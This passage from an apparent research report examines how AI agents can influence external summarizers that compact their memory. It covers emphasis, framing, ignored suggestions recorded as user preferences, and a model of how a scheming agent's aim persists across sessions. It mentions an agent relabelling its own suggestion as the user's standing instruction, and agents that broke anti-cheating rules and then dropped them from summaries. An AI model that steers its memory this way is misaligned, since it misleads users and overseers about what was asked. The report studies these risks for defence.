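Results from the simplest method in the study, which keeps only the last five turns, support this reading. It preserved 17.5% of the natural constraints but at most 0.4% of the inserted ones. The method copies text without judging it, and the user's message was more than 200 turns back, so in about 22 of the 126 sessions the constraint must have reappeared near the end in something the agent wrote or a tool returned. When the agent repeated the constraint, it preserved an instruction that the method would otherwise have lost.

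This is still not a controlled test of the agent's influence, because nobody compared the same session with and without the restatement. The natural constraints came from the issues the agents were trying to solve, so they were probably closer to the task than a rule about metric units and may have been easier to keep for that reason.

Salle and colleagues removed the agent's reasoning from the history before the agent wrote a summary. On a benchmark where agents reproduce research papers, GPT-5.4's score fell from 0.59 to 0.43, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex did not get worse. So for at least one model, what the agent had written about its work seems to have affected how well it continued. But the test covered only three papers with two runs each, and it measured later performance rather than the contents of the summary. Removing all the reasoning is also a much larger change than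 choosing between two equally good ways of writing it.

There appears to be no published experiment from 2026 that changes only the wording, order or repetition of an agent's own statements and measures what an external summarizer keeps. Such an experiment might find smaller effects than those for users' constraints. The Pi prompt, for example, reserves the constraints heading for what the user has said, so an emphatic remark from the agent doesn't belong there. It fits better under the headings for progress, key decisions and next steps.

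The size of the effect would also depend on how likely the summarizer was to keep the item anyway. If it keeps the agent's main unfinished task 95% of the time, better placement can add at most five percentage points. The summarizer might keep or drop an optional suggestion, such as the library migration in the billing example, so the agent's presentation could matter more there.

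## How the agent's account of events enters the summary

Position, repetition and emphasis affect whether an item reaches the summary. The agent can also influence how the summary presents it, because the agent wrote most of the explanations in the history. In the billing example, the test log doesn't show why the agent chose a workaround or whether it will last. A summarizer that covers these points must usually rely on what the agent wrote, and it may repeat the agent's interpretation along with the facts.

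### What only the agent can report

*Prune the Summary, Not the History* sorts the contents of a summary by where they come from. Values, names and observed results can come from a tool's output, so a reader can check them, but plans, intentions and interpretations have no such support when only the agent or the summarizer produced them. Some of the summary entries described in the paper carried forward one of the agent's earlier choices or presented a partial result as complete.

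Compaction prompts explicitly request plans and interpretations. *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026) reproduces the Codex prompt, which asks for current progress, key decisions, the user's constraints and preferences, next steps and critical data. Tool output can establish most of the data and some of the progress, but it rarely shows the reasons for a decision.

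Some systems also remove evidence by clearing tool results to shorten the history. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) describes this method as popular and its performance as competitive with summarization. If a system clears the results before summarizing, the summarizer can see that the agent ran a test and called it a success, but not what the test returned.

Giving the summarizer the tool results would probably greatly reduce the influence of the agent's account, but not eliminate it. In *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) asked four Chinese models to rate the severity of news events on a five-point scale. A headline with emotional wording and an approximate number raised the ratings by 0.65 to 0.88 points compared with a neutral headline about the same event. When the models also received the article, this bias shrank by 54 to 80% but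 remained in every model. The agent's report is roughly like the headline and the tool results are like the article, though the models in the study rated events and did not write summaries. An article also explains why an event matters, which a test log doesn't, so raw results may correct a claim that something worked more easily than a claim about what is important.

### Spin in medical abstracts

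In medical research, "spin" means reporting that makes a treatment look better than the results justify. *Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether spin misleads language models.

The study used 30 abstracts of cancer trials. Each abstract overstated the value of a treatment that had shown no statistically significant benefit on the trial's main outcome. Researchers in an earlier study had rewritten every abstract to remove the overstatement, keeping it within 25 words of the original length, and had replaced the names of treatments with labels such as "treatment A". In one breast cancer trial, for example, the time until the disease progressed did not differ significantly between two drugs (hazard ratio 0.92, p = 0.43). The original abstract concludes that treatment A was "at least as effective as comparator B", and the rewritten one concludes that it was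 not more effective.

Yun and colleagues gave both versions to 22 models, all from 2024 or earlier. Seven were commercial models from the GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 families. Eight were general open-weight models from the Llama, Mistral and OLMo families, and seven were biomedical models.

Each model rated from 0 to 10 how likely the treatment was to benefit patients. Spin raised the models' ratings by 3.38 points on average, compared with 0.71 for the clinicians and cancer researchers who had answered the same question in the earlier study. Every model shifted more than the experts did, with increases ranging from 1.24 points for BioMedGPT 7B to 6.05 for AlpaCare 7B.

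A model could recognize spin and still be influenced by it. When asked directly whether an abstract contained spin, the models were right 67% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 97% of the time, yet spin still raised its ratings by 2.50 points.

In the part of the study closest to an agent's memory, all 22 models summarized the abstracts in language a fifth grader could understand. Three models that had been good at detecting spin then rated the treatments again from the summaries alone.

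| Model giving the rating | Effect of spin in the abstract | Effect of spin after summarization |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.50 | 2.47 |
| GPT-4o mini | 3.57 | 3.59 |
| OpenBioLLM 70B | 4.40 | 4.32 |

By this measure, the summaries kept almost all of the spin. The scores depended much more on which model gave the rating than on which wrote the summary, so choosing a different summarizer from the 22 would not have helped much. In one case, Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B summarized a trial of a leukemia drug for children. Its summary of the original abstract said that survival was about the same with and without the drug, but also that using it "was a good thing for survival". Its summary of the rewritten abstract said that the drug was no better than the regular medicine.

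The results call for some caution because no human readers judged the summaries, and the models that did were themselves susceptible to spin. The two versions of an abstract also don't always contain the same facts. In the breast cancer pair, for example, only the rewritten version gives the death rates, and a summarizer can't restore a result missing from its source. The study therefore measures the combined effect of selective reporting and wording. The argument about editorial influence concerns equally good reports, but an agent that left out an unfavorable result would be doing worse work.

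The effect was also smaller on a second set of 150 abstracts from other fields, for which GPT-4o wrote the versions without spin. In this set, spin raised the ratings by 1.99 points on average, and by 0.80 to 1.70 points when the three judges read summaries.

When Yun and colleagues asked the models to check each of the original 30 pairs for spin before rating the treatment, spin's effect on the ratings fell from 3.38 to 1.14 points. The models apparently could use what they knew about spin, but often didn't unless prompted. This test covered only ratings, so it doesn't show that the same request would make summaries more neutral.

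### What newer models do

Nobody appears to have published a direct replication on newer models, and the related evidence is mixed. In *Evidence Use and Identifier-Conditioned Prior Knowledge in Large Language Model Classification*, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.5 classified cancer trials with 96 to 97% accuracy. But in *Evaluating large language models for evidence-based clinical question answering*, GPT-5 often overstated the strength of medical evidence. In one case, it wrote that no randomized trials of an operation existed but still answered that the operation worked. Neither study compared versions of the same text with and without spin.

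*Recognizing Is Not Reversing* (Liu, 2026) comes closer. Liu tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen-Plus and Kimi-K2.6, and used another model to turn 60 news articles into 540 slanted versions that kept the same facts. Some versions used more loaded words, some changed which person or group was the grammatical subject, and others changed the order of the information. Each tested model diagnosed the slant in an article, then used its diagnosis to rewrite the article with as little framing as possible.

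The rewrites scored about 0.84 out of 1 for preserving the facts, but they reversed only 4 to 7% of the slanted edits. Even when a model had correctly identified the type and direction of the slant, it reversed 75 of 1,052 edits, or 7%. Changes in order were the hardest to undo, with reversal rates of 1 to 4%. The framing in Report B of the billing example comes partly from order, because the report puts the library migration at the end.

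This is better evidence than the spin study on one point, because the presentation varies while the facts stay the same. But the score counts whether a model undid particular recorded edits, so a rewrite might make an article more neutral in some other way without getting credit. It is also easier to keep an article's structure when rewriting it at full length than when summarizing it. A summarizer with set headings has to reorganize the material, which could remove some of the original order.

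### When a suggestion becomes the user's preference

A memory system can also attribute one party's view to another. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether personal assistants can tell a suggestion the user accepted from one the user ignored. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) had already found that how well six models could distinguish their own output from a user's words depended on how the conversation memory was organized.

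In one of Chen and colleagues' cases, the assistant suggested buying audiobooks narrated by their authors instead of by celebrities. The user didn't respond to the suggestion and asked, "When does my passport expire?" LangMem, a memory system, recorded that the user "prefers author-narrated audiobooks over celebrity-narrated editions" and cited a choice the user never made as an example. When the user later asked for another audiobook, all four agents tested followed the supposed preference without checking. DeepSeek-Flash wrote the memories, while three of the four agents ran on other models, so having a different model write the memories didn't prevent the error here.

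In a second case, the assistant suggests booking campsites automatically whenever one becomes available, and the user never agrees. Later, a booking requires a $95 non-refundable deposit. Agents running on DeepSeek, Gemini and Qwen all asked the user before booking when they used memories produced by a system called MemOS. Chen and colleagues then added the assistant's earlier suggestion to the memory, without noting whether the user had accepted it, and all three agents booked without asking. When the memory also recorded that the user had not accepted the suggestion, DeepSeek and Qwen asked again, but Gemini still booked. Because the researchers inserted the suggestion themselves, this case shows how such a memory can affect an agent's decision, but it doesn't measure how often a summarizer would include one.

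The full benchmark has 160 scenarios, each with five versions in which the user accepts, ignores, limits or later revises a suggestion, or never receives one. The resulting 800 tests are set in conversation histories of 18 sessions each. One measure counts the pairs in which an agent both acts on an accepted suggestion and asks first about an ignored one. No combination of the four agents and four memory systems got more than 23% of these pairs right. Agents that had the whole conversation did no better, at 3 to 14%, which suggests that much of the failure comes from the agents that read the memory rather than from the summarizer.

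Another comparison comes close to measuring editorial influence. Chen and colleagues compared histories in which the user ignored a suggestion with histories in which the assistant made a neutral remark instead. The suggestion made agents more likely to carry out the action later, by an average of 28 percentage points across the four memory systems and 35 points with the full conversation. Passing the history through another model's memory weakened the effect of an ignored suggestion but left most of it. However, the comparison does not examine what the memories contain or test different wordings of a suggestion.

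Chen and colleagues also examined the stored memories of two complete personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, each running on two models. The agents kept 22 to 65% of the suggestions the user had ignored, and recorded 86 to 100% of those they kept as confirmed information or facts about the user. Multiplying the two rates for each setup shows that 19 to 63% of all ignored suggestions were stored as if the user had approved them. OpenJarvis was about as likely to keep a suggestion the user had ignored as one the user had accepted.

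These stored errors did not always change what the agents did. An ignored suggestion raised the rate at which Hermes running on Qwen acted by 24 points, but changed that rate by no more than three points in the other three setups. Memory systems also differed widely. In a smaller test of 40 scenarios, LangMem turned 77% of the ignored suggestions it kept into general user preferences, compared with 10% for Mem0 and 2% for MemOS.

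This is difficult partly because users often leave their wishes unclear. In a sample of real chatbot conversations, Chen and colleagues identified 395 suggestions about how the assistant should proceed. Users explicitly accepted only 7%, went along with 41% without agreeing, and did not respond to 24%. In the billing example, a user who answers a report about the library migration with "thanks, now look at the invoices" has not approved the migration. A memory entry that reads "user plans to move to the newer library" would present the agent's opinion as the user's plan, even though the agent offered it only as an opinion.

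### Summarizers add framing of their own

Summarizers change the framing of what they read, which the discussion above might seem to overlook by treating them as simply passing on the agent's view. A critic could argue that this reframing breaks the connection between the agent's account and the summary.

*How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan et al., 2025) measured how often a summary's sentiment differs from its source's. Four models summarized 1,000 Amazon reviews and 1,000 news interviews, and GPT-4o mini classified each source and summary as positive, negative or neutral. The classification changed for 14.5 to 16% of the reviews with three of the models and for 34.5% with Phi-3-mini, a small model. It changed for 22 to 26% of the interviews with all four models.

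Most of these changes were toward neutral. Reviews most often went from positive to neutral, and interviews from negative to neutral, although the models also shifted 7 to 9% of the interviews from neutral to negative. Reversals between positive and negative never exceeded 4% of a model's summaries. Some of the measured changes may be classifier errors, and a three-way tone label doesn't capture who made a claim or how important it seems. The models were fairly old, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.

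*Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2026) examined 15,499 one-sentence summaries of BBC articles by 27 systems. A jury of three language models judged whether each summary framed events, meaning that it presented them through a particular interpretation, and the results were adjusted using 320 expert judgments. Larger models such as GPT-4 and Claude often framed more of their summaries than human writers did. In one example, a person wrote that a study had found meat from donkeys, goats and water buffalo in some South African burgers and sausages, while a model wrote of "a growing scandal". The paper did not check whether the framing was already in the articles, so it can't show how much of it the models added.

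Even if summarizers add a lot of framing, the agent can keep its influence. Suppose the agent presents the migration as urgent in one report and as optional in another. If the summarizer drops the urgency from a share *a* of the summaries based on the first report, and adds urgency to a share *b* of those based on the second, the agent's influence over that framing is at least

(1 − a) − b

For example, if *a* is 0.35 and *b* is 0.05, the result is 0.60. The summarizer's changes remove the agent's influence completely only if the migration appears urgent in the summaries equally often after both reports. The rates that Alessa and colleagues found can't be used directly in this formula, because they don't measure how the summaries would have differed if the sources had been written differently. Still, a summarizer that leaves the tone unchanged in roughly 65 to 85% of cases is unlikely to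 be ignoring the source.

### Why an altered frame need not favor the agent

Judging by these studies, the facts an agent chooses to report seem to reach the summary more reliably than its tone. Its conclusions and the order of its points can also survive, as they did in the medical summaries and in Liu's rewrites. Summarizers more often change the tone, the degree of certainty and who is said to hold a view. None of these changes consistently helps the agent.

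A summary that is more neutral than the agent's account loses some of the agent's enthusiasm. If the agent describes the newer library warmly, the summary might mention it only as the reason for a workaround. A more negative summary could be worse for the agent. If it presents the three rounding problems as a sign that the repair was poor, the next instance might redo the work and never consider the migration.

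Other changes can strengthen a claim. *Explicit, Not Longer* (2026) argues that memory systems tend to remove hedges written in ordinary prose because they look like padding. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) gives evidence that systems that extract facts can turn a casual, tentative remark into a confident one. If the agent writes that moving to the newer library "might be worth considering", a summarizer could shorten this to "move to newer library", which is neutral in tone but turns the suggestion into an instruction. This could also hurt an agent that wanted its successor to be careful. If "the workaround seems to hold" became "the workaround holds", the successor would have less reason to test it.

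## How far steering can replace writing the memory directly

The summary "move to newer library" keeps the agent's idea but loses its wording and doubts. The agent could have kept all three by writing the memory file itself. Direct writing gives an agent five abilities, and an external summarizer weakens some of them much more than others.

| Power | With direct writing | With steering |
|---|---|---|
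| Getting an item in | Certain | Often likely for a theme or next step, less so for a passing remark |
| Fixing its exact wording | Complete | Weak, except perhaps for short strings such as file names |
| Keeping other items out | The agent omits them | Reliable only for things nobody else recorded |
| Revising old entries | The agent edits or deletes them | The agent can state a correction, but the summarizer decides what to do with it |
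| Giving an item authority | The agent chooses the heading and label | Depends on whom the summarizer credits with the item |

### Where steering comes close

Steering works best for getting a broad item, such as a next step, into memory. In the billing example, the next instance only has to learn that the migration is unfinished, and any of dozens of different sentences would be enough for that.

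Some content can reach memory without anyone stating it. In *RAG in a Trenchcoat*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested memory systems on histories in which a user had worked through several cases in the same way without describing the procedure, then asked for the steps for a new case. Their own system, BRIDGE, has a model write a note about each block of conversation. It reproduced 88% of the expected steps, compared with 49 to 55% for three other systems, which store separate facts or links between them. Removing the original text and leaving only the notes made no clear difference, so the notes must have preserved the pattern.

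An agent's habits might pass to later instances in the same way. If an agent ends every repair by proposing a redesign, notes on several sessions could make this look like the normal procedure. However, the patterns in the test came from the user's work, and a summarizer might pay less attention to patterns in the agent's behavior.

### Wording, omission and deletion

Steering gives the agent much less control over wording. Liu and colleagues also tested BRIDGE on LongMemEval-S, with GPT-4.1 mini writing the notes and GPT-4o answering the questions. On questions about what the assistant had said earlier, accuracy was 98% when GPT-4o received some of the original conversation and 68% when it received only the notes. Accuracy did not clearly change on any other type of question. The prompt for the notes includes an instruction to keep the user's exact phrasing but none to keep the assistant's,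 which may explain much of the loss.

Telling the summarizer what to preserve doesn't always help. In a case study, *Context Compaction Theory* gave Anthropic's compaction service a list of 15,000 items and told it that the summary would be used only to check whether a given item was on the list. Answers based on the summary were close to random guesses, and much worse than those from a Bloom filter of the same size, a standard data structure for this job. A control experiment traced the errors to compaction. This is an extreme test, because an agent would rarely need to pass on so much exact information, but an agent still can't count on instructions to preserve even one precise sentence.

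A direct writer can keep something out of memory by leaving it out. A steering agent can't do this with the user's messages or the tool results, because they are in the history regardless of what it writes. It has full control only over things that nobody else recorded, such as a private doubt about the workaround. It can avoid repeating a user's constraint, which may make the constraint less likely to survive, but the summarizer still reads the original.

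An external summarizer may be safer than a self-written summary for preserving rules. When Salle and colleagues had agents rebuild programs under rules against cheating, the cheating began before the first compaction, so losing the rules in a summary could not have caused it. They suggest that cheating might instead cause the rules to be lost, because an agent that is already breaking a rule has little incentive to restate it. They did not test this, but if it is right, a separate model with no stake in the violation would be more likely to keep the rule.

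An agent cannot delete an old entry by steering. It can report that a plan is obsolete, but the summarizer might keep the plan anyway. In *KEEPER*, Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026) describe a simulated environment in which a model rewrote an agent's memory after every step. At one point the memory recorded that the agent was in the bathroom and that a metal pot contained an unknown substance. The next observation showed a kitchen and an empty pot. The model corrected the room in the new memory but still recorded the substance in the pot.

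The false claim about the pot then survived several more updates, despite repeated observations that the pot was empty. It eventually became vague and disappeared, but no update corrected it. The location became wrong again after the correction. Choi and colleagues chose this episode after the fact, and their agents ran on small models, so it doesn't show how common such errors are. But it clearly shows that newer evidence can fail to replace an older claim. An agent's correction could fail in the same way, and its mistakes could persist despite later evidence against them.

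How well a correction works also depends on the type of memory. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026) simulated assistants whose users told them facts over 50 sessions and later changed some of those facts. With GPT-6 Luna, a system that never lost a stored fact gave an outdated value for 85% of the changed items, because it kept the old versions too. A system that used a repeatedly rewritten summary gave outdated values for 13%. So when the agent reports a change of plan, the new plan is more likely to replace the old one in a summary than in a store that keeps adding entries.

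### Can the agent predict the summarizer?

An agent's habits can influence a summary even when the agent has no idea what the summarizer will keep. But the agent must be able to predict this at least roughly to steer the summary in a chosen direction.

*Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) examined what 13 models treat as important when they summarize. Each model summarized the same documents in 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 words, on the assumption that a model with less space drops the least important information first. The documents were abstracts of clinical trials, sections of papers on astrophysics and computational linguistics, and transcripts of meetings. For each type of document, the researchers compiled 10 to 21 questions that summaries typically answer and measured how fully each summary answered them.

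The models clearly prioritized some kinds of information over others. Even ten-word summaries of the clinical trials tended to cover the focus of the study and the condition treated, while the study design and the statistical significance of the results mostly appeared in summaries of 100 words or more. Different models largely kept the same information, and models from the same family were not consistently more similar in what they kept than models from different families.

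The researchers also asked the models to rate the importance of each question from 1 to 5. These ratings correlated poorly with the importance implied by the models' own summaries, averaging 0.33 and ranging from 0.12 for OLMo to 0.56 for GPT-4o mini. In one example, a model rated the importance of statistical results at 4 and the physicians in the study rated it at 5, but the model's summaries implied a rating of 2.5.

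In the study, each model's priorities had a correlation of 0.98 across repeated runs, but a baseline that selected content at random scored 0.92, because averaging over many documents makes almost any method look stable. A stricter test compared the individual claims in repeated summaries of the same document. Agreement was about 0.75 to 0.80, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. An agent could therefore predict which kinds of information will survive better than it could predict whether a particular claim will.

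Because models agree so much about what to keep, an agent's own summaries are a reasonable guide to what another model would write. A separate summarizer won't necessarily prioritize different information, even if it comes from a different company. An agent might therefore sometimes be able to steer the memory without knowing which model writes it.

But the ratings match behavior poorly, so an agent can't find out what will survive just by asking itself what matters. Developers likewise need to run a summarizer on real histories and check what it keeps, rather than rely on its description of its priorities.

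Both conclusions may need revising for agents in 2026. The models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, and the stronger ones described their own priorities better, so newer models may do better. The study also used finished documents and one type of prompt. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, retention depended heavily on the prompt, so an agent that doesn't know the prompt could badly misjudge what the summary will keep.

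There is also some evidence that models differ more when they summarize agents' work. Salle and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 write the summaries for agents that were reproducing research papers. Claude Opus 4.6 did about as well with Haiku's summaries as with its own, but GPT-5.4's score fell from 0.59 to 0.43 and GPT-5.3-Codex's from 0.38 to 0.18. Salle and colleagues think Haiku and Opus may work well together because they come from the same company, but this explanation is tentative because the test included only three papers.

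### What repeated summaries do to an item

A long job can involve dozens of compactions. In the program-rebuilding test, where agents summarized their own work, the first summary omitted an average of 0.9 of the three rules. The tenth omitted 1.9 and the thirtieth 2.65. Once a summary omitted a rule, nothing in the later history restated it.

The loss slowed after the first summary. About 69% of the rules survived the first compaction. If each later compaction had kept the same share, about 3% would have survived ten compactions, but about 36% did. An item that gets into the first summary therefore seems much more likely to survive each later one than it was to survive the first. This may be because some models keep rules much better than others. Claude Opus 4.6 never dropped all three rules from a summary, while GPT-5.3-Codex dropped all three in 80% of its summaries.

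*Context Compaction Theory* explains why some loss is unavoidable. A summary resembles a one-way message, because the writer has to finish it before knowing what the reader will need, and the reader can't ask for more. The paper proves that the shortest summary that can answer a given set of questions within a given error rate is exactly as long as the shortest one-way message that can do so. For example, if the question could be about any one of *n* unrelated yes-or-no facts, the required length grows in proportion to *n*.

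An agent that writes its own notes faces the same limit. It can choose what to put in memory, but it can't fit more information into the same space. The theorem covers a single compaction by the best possible summarizer, so we can't use it to predict which items a real summarizer will drop.

Zhu and colleagues measured how many facts were missing from different kinds of memory after 50 sessions. Users had stated all the facts in the first eight sessions. In one kind, the model managed its own notes, and in another it kept a running summary.

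| Model | Missing from self-managed notes | Missing from summary |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 76% | 88% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 9% | 56% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17% | 22% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1% | 60% |

With the two newer models, the notes preserved far more than the summaries. The same model wrote both, so the gap comes from how the memory works. Zhu and colleagues think such differences reflect how much each system keeps. Still, an agent that loses control of its notes and must rely on repeated summaries could lose much of its ability to preserve details.

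In another test, Zhu and colleagues changed the model that maintained the memory at session 30 but kept the same model reading it. When GPT-6 Luna took over from GPT-4o mini, the share of stored facts lost by the end was 21 percentage points lower than without the change. Switching from GPT-6 Luna to GPT-4o mini raised the loss by 18 points. But a stronger model did not always help. In a third kind of memory, which repeatedly consolidates its contents, replacing Claude Haiku 4.5 with the other Claude model raised the loss by 64 points. A developer who changes the summarizer could therefore disrupt an agent's influence, even if the agent had learned to predict the previous summarizer fairly well.

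### A simple model of how long an aim lasts

Worries about scheming across sessions are more about aims than individual facts. We made the following model for this report, only as an illustration. It shows how an aim's survival in memory affects how common the aim becomes.

Suppose that each session starts from a summary of the previous one. If an aim was present in the previous session, the new instance picks it up from the summary with probability *r*. If it doesn't, the aim can still arise afresh during the session with probability *q*. In the long run, the share *p* of sessions with the aim satisfies

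p = rp + (1 − rp)q

which gives

p = q / (1 − r(1 − q))

The aim stays present for an average of 1 / ((1 − r)(1 − q)) consecutive sessions. The table uses *q* = 0.05, which means the aim arises by itself in one session out of 20.

| Chance of surviving a summary (*r*) | Long-run share of sessions | Average run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 1.1 sessions |
| 0.383 | 8% | 1.7 sessions |
| 0.95 | 51% | 21 sessions |
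| 1 | 100% | Permanent |

The value 0.383 is the rate at which gpt-oss kept a user's constraint worded as important in tests by Wang and colleagues. The rate could be quite different for an agent's aim rather than a user's constraint. At 0.383, memory makes the aim only slightly more common than it would be with no memory.

The share rises steeply as *r* approaches 1. If an agent writes its aim into a file nobody edits, and every later instance adopts what it reads, *r* is 1. The aim would then be present in more than half of such files after 14 sessions and eventually in all of them. If a summarizer drops the aim once in 20 sessions, the long-run share is roughly halved. If a session includes five compactions and the aim survives each with probability 0.95, *r* falls to about 0.77 and the share to 19%.

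Steering works in the opposite direction. An instance that takes up the aim may restate it, which raises *r*, whereas nobody restated the lost rules against cheating. So *r* depends on the agent as well as the summarizer.

The result is very different for an aim that training has put into the model's weights, because *q* is then close to 1. If *q* is 0.95, for example, the aim is present in 95% of sessions even when the memory never passes it on. Perfect memory could add only the remaining 5%, so an external summarizer can barely change how often the aim is present.

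This simplified model keeps *r* and *q* constant, follows only one chain of sessions, and assumes that no user or developer reviews the memory. It also assumes that the next instance adopts any aim that reaches it, which may not be true.

### Why survival is not yet influence

Liu and colleagues tested whether a model follows a rule in its memory. In one of their 20 scenarios, a user mentions while discussing an incident that every public-facing endpoint (an address where a program accepts requests) must limit how often people can use it. Later, the user asks for a new password-reset endpoint without mentioning the limit, and the answer passes only if it includes a limit.

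BRIDGE retrieved the part of the conversation containing the rule in all 20 scenarios, but the model often ignored the rule. In 12 of 13 failures, the model had received the rule in the user's original words. The rule was one remark among many, in one of ten blocks of text.

The researchers then changed only how the model saw the retrieved memory. An extra call to a model picked out the user's lasting rules and put them at the top, under a heading that labeled them as standing instructions. The model followed the rule in 18 of 19 scored cases, up from 10 of 19. When the extra call produced a general summary instead, the model followed the rule in 8 of 20.

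This is a large effect for a small test, but it has several possible causes. The new heading included an instruction to apply the rules, while the heading for the general summary did not. The rules also became shorter and more prominent. In a harder version with more distracting material, the general summary also helped. It worked in 12 of 18 cases, compared with 15 of 19 for the standing instructions and 8 of 19 for the unchanged memory. So presenting the rules as the user's instructions may matter, but so may making them easier to find.

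Results from Zhu and colleagues also suggest that a model can have information and fail to use it. They tested models on the same remembered facts with direct questions and with tasks that depended on the answers, such as writing an email to the user's nutritionist. Models did worse on the tasks. When the whole memory was in the prompt, the fact was often still there, but the model missed it while doing the task.

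In the persistence model, *r* is therefore the probability that the aim survives the summary multiplied by the probability that the next instance adopts it. If an aim survives 95% of the time and the next instance adopts it as often as the model followed the rule in the unchanged memory (10 of 19), the long-run share is about 10%. If the next instance adopts it as often as the model followed standing instructions (18 of 19), the share is about 34%. These figures show only how sensitive the result is to presentation, because the test measured obedience to a user's rule, and a model might be much less likely to adopt an agent's aim.

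One of the most valuable things a direct writer can do, therefore, is give an entry the user's authority. If the agent can edit the file freely, it can put the library migration under a heading for the user's standing instructions, and a later instance may have no way to tell that the user never asked for it. With an external summarizer, the agent gets that result only if the summarizer makes a mistake, like the one Chen and colleagues saw when a memory system recorded an ignored suggestion as the user's preference. In their prompt, Liu and colleagues ask only for rules the user imposed. A summarizer that followed this prompt correctly would leave the migration out, however often the agent had recommended it.

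## What limits the agent's influence

A summarizer whose prompt asks only for the user's rules still reads everything the agent wrote. Developers can limit the agent's influence more directly by not showing its text to the summarizer. They can also give the summary a fixed purpose, restrict its length, label its contents or treat the agent's claims with suspicion.

### Reading only the user's messages

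Premise 1 fails if the summarizer never reads the agent's text. Wang and colleagues built a constraint extractor on this principle. Each time the user sends a message, a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, checks it for standing instructions and adds any it finds to a list. Compaction doesn't change the list, and the software appends it to each new summary.

| Scenario | Constraints kept by summaries | Constraints kept by extractor | Compliance with summary alone | Compliance with list added |
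|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 12% | 94% | 54% | 96% |
| Research | 5% | 95% | 54% | 96% |
| Chat | 1% | 90% | 54% | 93% |

Each compliance question had only two possible answers, so 54% is close to guessing. The rates for summaries are averages over six methods, two of which don't write summaries, so the extractor's lead over a good summarizer can be much smaller. In research sessions, for example, GPT-5.4-mini kept 98% of the constraints under the Pi prompt. But in chats, retention stayed below 40% even with a prompt written to preserve constraints, so a separate extractor seems well worth having there. It also takes only 0.03 seconds for a research session with one user message and at most 13 seconds for a long chat.

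If the extractor doesn't read the agent's commentary, that commentary can't obscure a user's rule, so the agent should have almost no influence over whether the rule survives. But the extractor protects only the user's instructions. Its list accompanies an ordinary summary, and the model that writes that summary still reads the whole history. In the billing example, the library migration could still appear in the summary as an open task.

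Some systems apply a similar restriction to facts about the user. Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026), in *A Life of Its Own*, examined the code and prompts of twelve open-source projects for AI assistants and companions. The memory prompt in GAIA, an assistant, tells the model to count the user's own statements as evidence about the user and to exclude the assistant's claims. Miru, a companion app, instead stores its model's impressions of the user. GAIA's rule could prevent errors like the one in which a memory system recorded an ignored suggestion as the user's preference. However, the rule is only an instruction, and Feng and colleagues did not run the systems, so they can't say how often the model follows it.

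Even a perfect filter of this kind would leave the agent some influence, because the agent affects what the user writes. If it raises the migration in every report, the user may eventually reply, "Fine, plan it for next month." The user did agree, but the agent chose the subject. The reply also makes little sense without the report it answers, so the summarizer must either read some of the agent's text or store an approval without knowing what the user approved.

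To get a useful record of the work, a developer will probably have to include files and tool results as well. The agent affects these too, because it decides which commands to run and writes many of the files it later reads. If it runs a compatibility check on the newer library, the library appears in the tool results even if the agent never recommends it.

Excluding the agent's text can also lose a lot of useful information. In a research session with one user message and about 300 other turns, a memory based only on the user's words would contain little more than the original request. The conversation test LongMemEval-S includes questions about what the assistant said. A model using a memory that excluded the assistant's messages could answer these only if the user had repeated the information. BRIDGE's notes covered both sides of the conversation, but it still did much worse on these questions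 when the answering model had only those notes.

*DyadMem* (Tao, Zhong et al., 2026) gives another reason to keep some of the agent's text. It distinguishes facts about a user from what an agent has learned about working with that user, such as a procedure they have settled on together. For all 20 models tested, memory containing both kinds of information worked better than general lessons from past tasks. This is only indirect evidence about the effect of excluding the agent's text, because the comparison was not with a memory built from the user's messages alone. A filter that removed the agent's text would also keep some of the second kind of information, because users state some of their working preferences themselves.

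### Keeping the user's messages word for word

A less drastic option is to summarize the history but keep the user's original messages with the summary. OpenAI's *Compact conversation*, the reference page for one of its compaction services, describes the output as all of the user's messages followed by one compaction item. Codex calls this service automatically once a conversation passes a set length (Bolin, 2026, *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*).

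It is less clear whether Codex keeps every message. According to *Codex CLI Context Compaction* (Vaughan, 2026), an independent guide, it keeps at most the latest 20,000 tokens of user messages. The two accounts may describe different versions of the software or different stages of the process. Users often give standing instructions at the start, and a limit that keeps only recent messages would remove those first. OpenAI also offers automatic compaction within ordinary requests. Developers who use it may discard everything before the latest compaction item, and the user's earlier words then survive only in the form that item preserves.

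Keeping the user's messages prevents the agent from crowding them out or causing the summarizer to distort them. A later instance can then compare the summary with what the user asked for. In the billing example, it could see that the user asked for twelve tests to be repaired and never mentioned a migration. But the agent may still influence the compaction item. Because OpenAI encrypts that item, a user can't check how much of the agent's account it contains.

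The drawback is that conversations consisting mostly of user messages hardly shrink. In *Compact a Response with Conversations API*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, matias_torem described a chatbot for online stores whose input grew from about 7,000 to 19,000 tokens, although compaction was supposed to start at 10,000. Another forum member suggested that this happened because the service doesn't compact user messages. This is one developer's experience, and a software fault could have contributed. A long autonomous job has few user messages, so keeping them would take up much less space.

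### The summarizer's own priorities

Premise 2 is weaker when the summarizer has firm priorities of its own. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested whether agents still follow a company's rules after compaction. Each history included a rule, such as a ban on sending email outside the company, followed by unrelated tasks. A model then summarized the history, and the agent received a request that would break the rule. None of the seven models tested broke a rule when given the full history, but they did so in 30% of the tests after compaction.

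To see where the failures came from, Chen combined three summarizers with three agents. The table gives the share of tests in which the agent broke the rule, with 15 tests per combination. The averages are calculated from Chen's figures.

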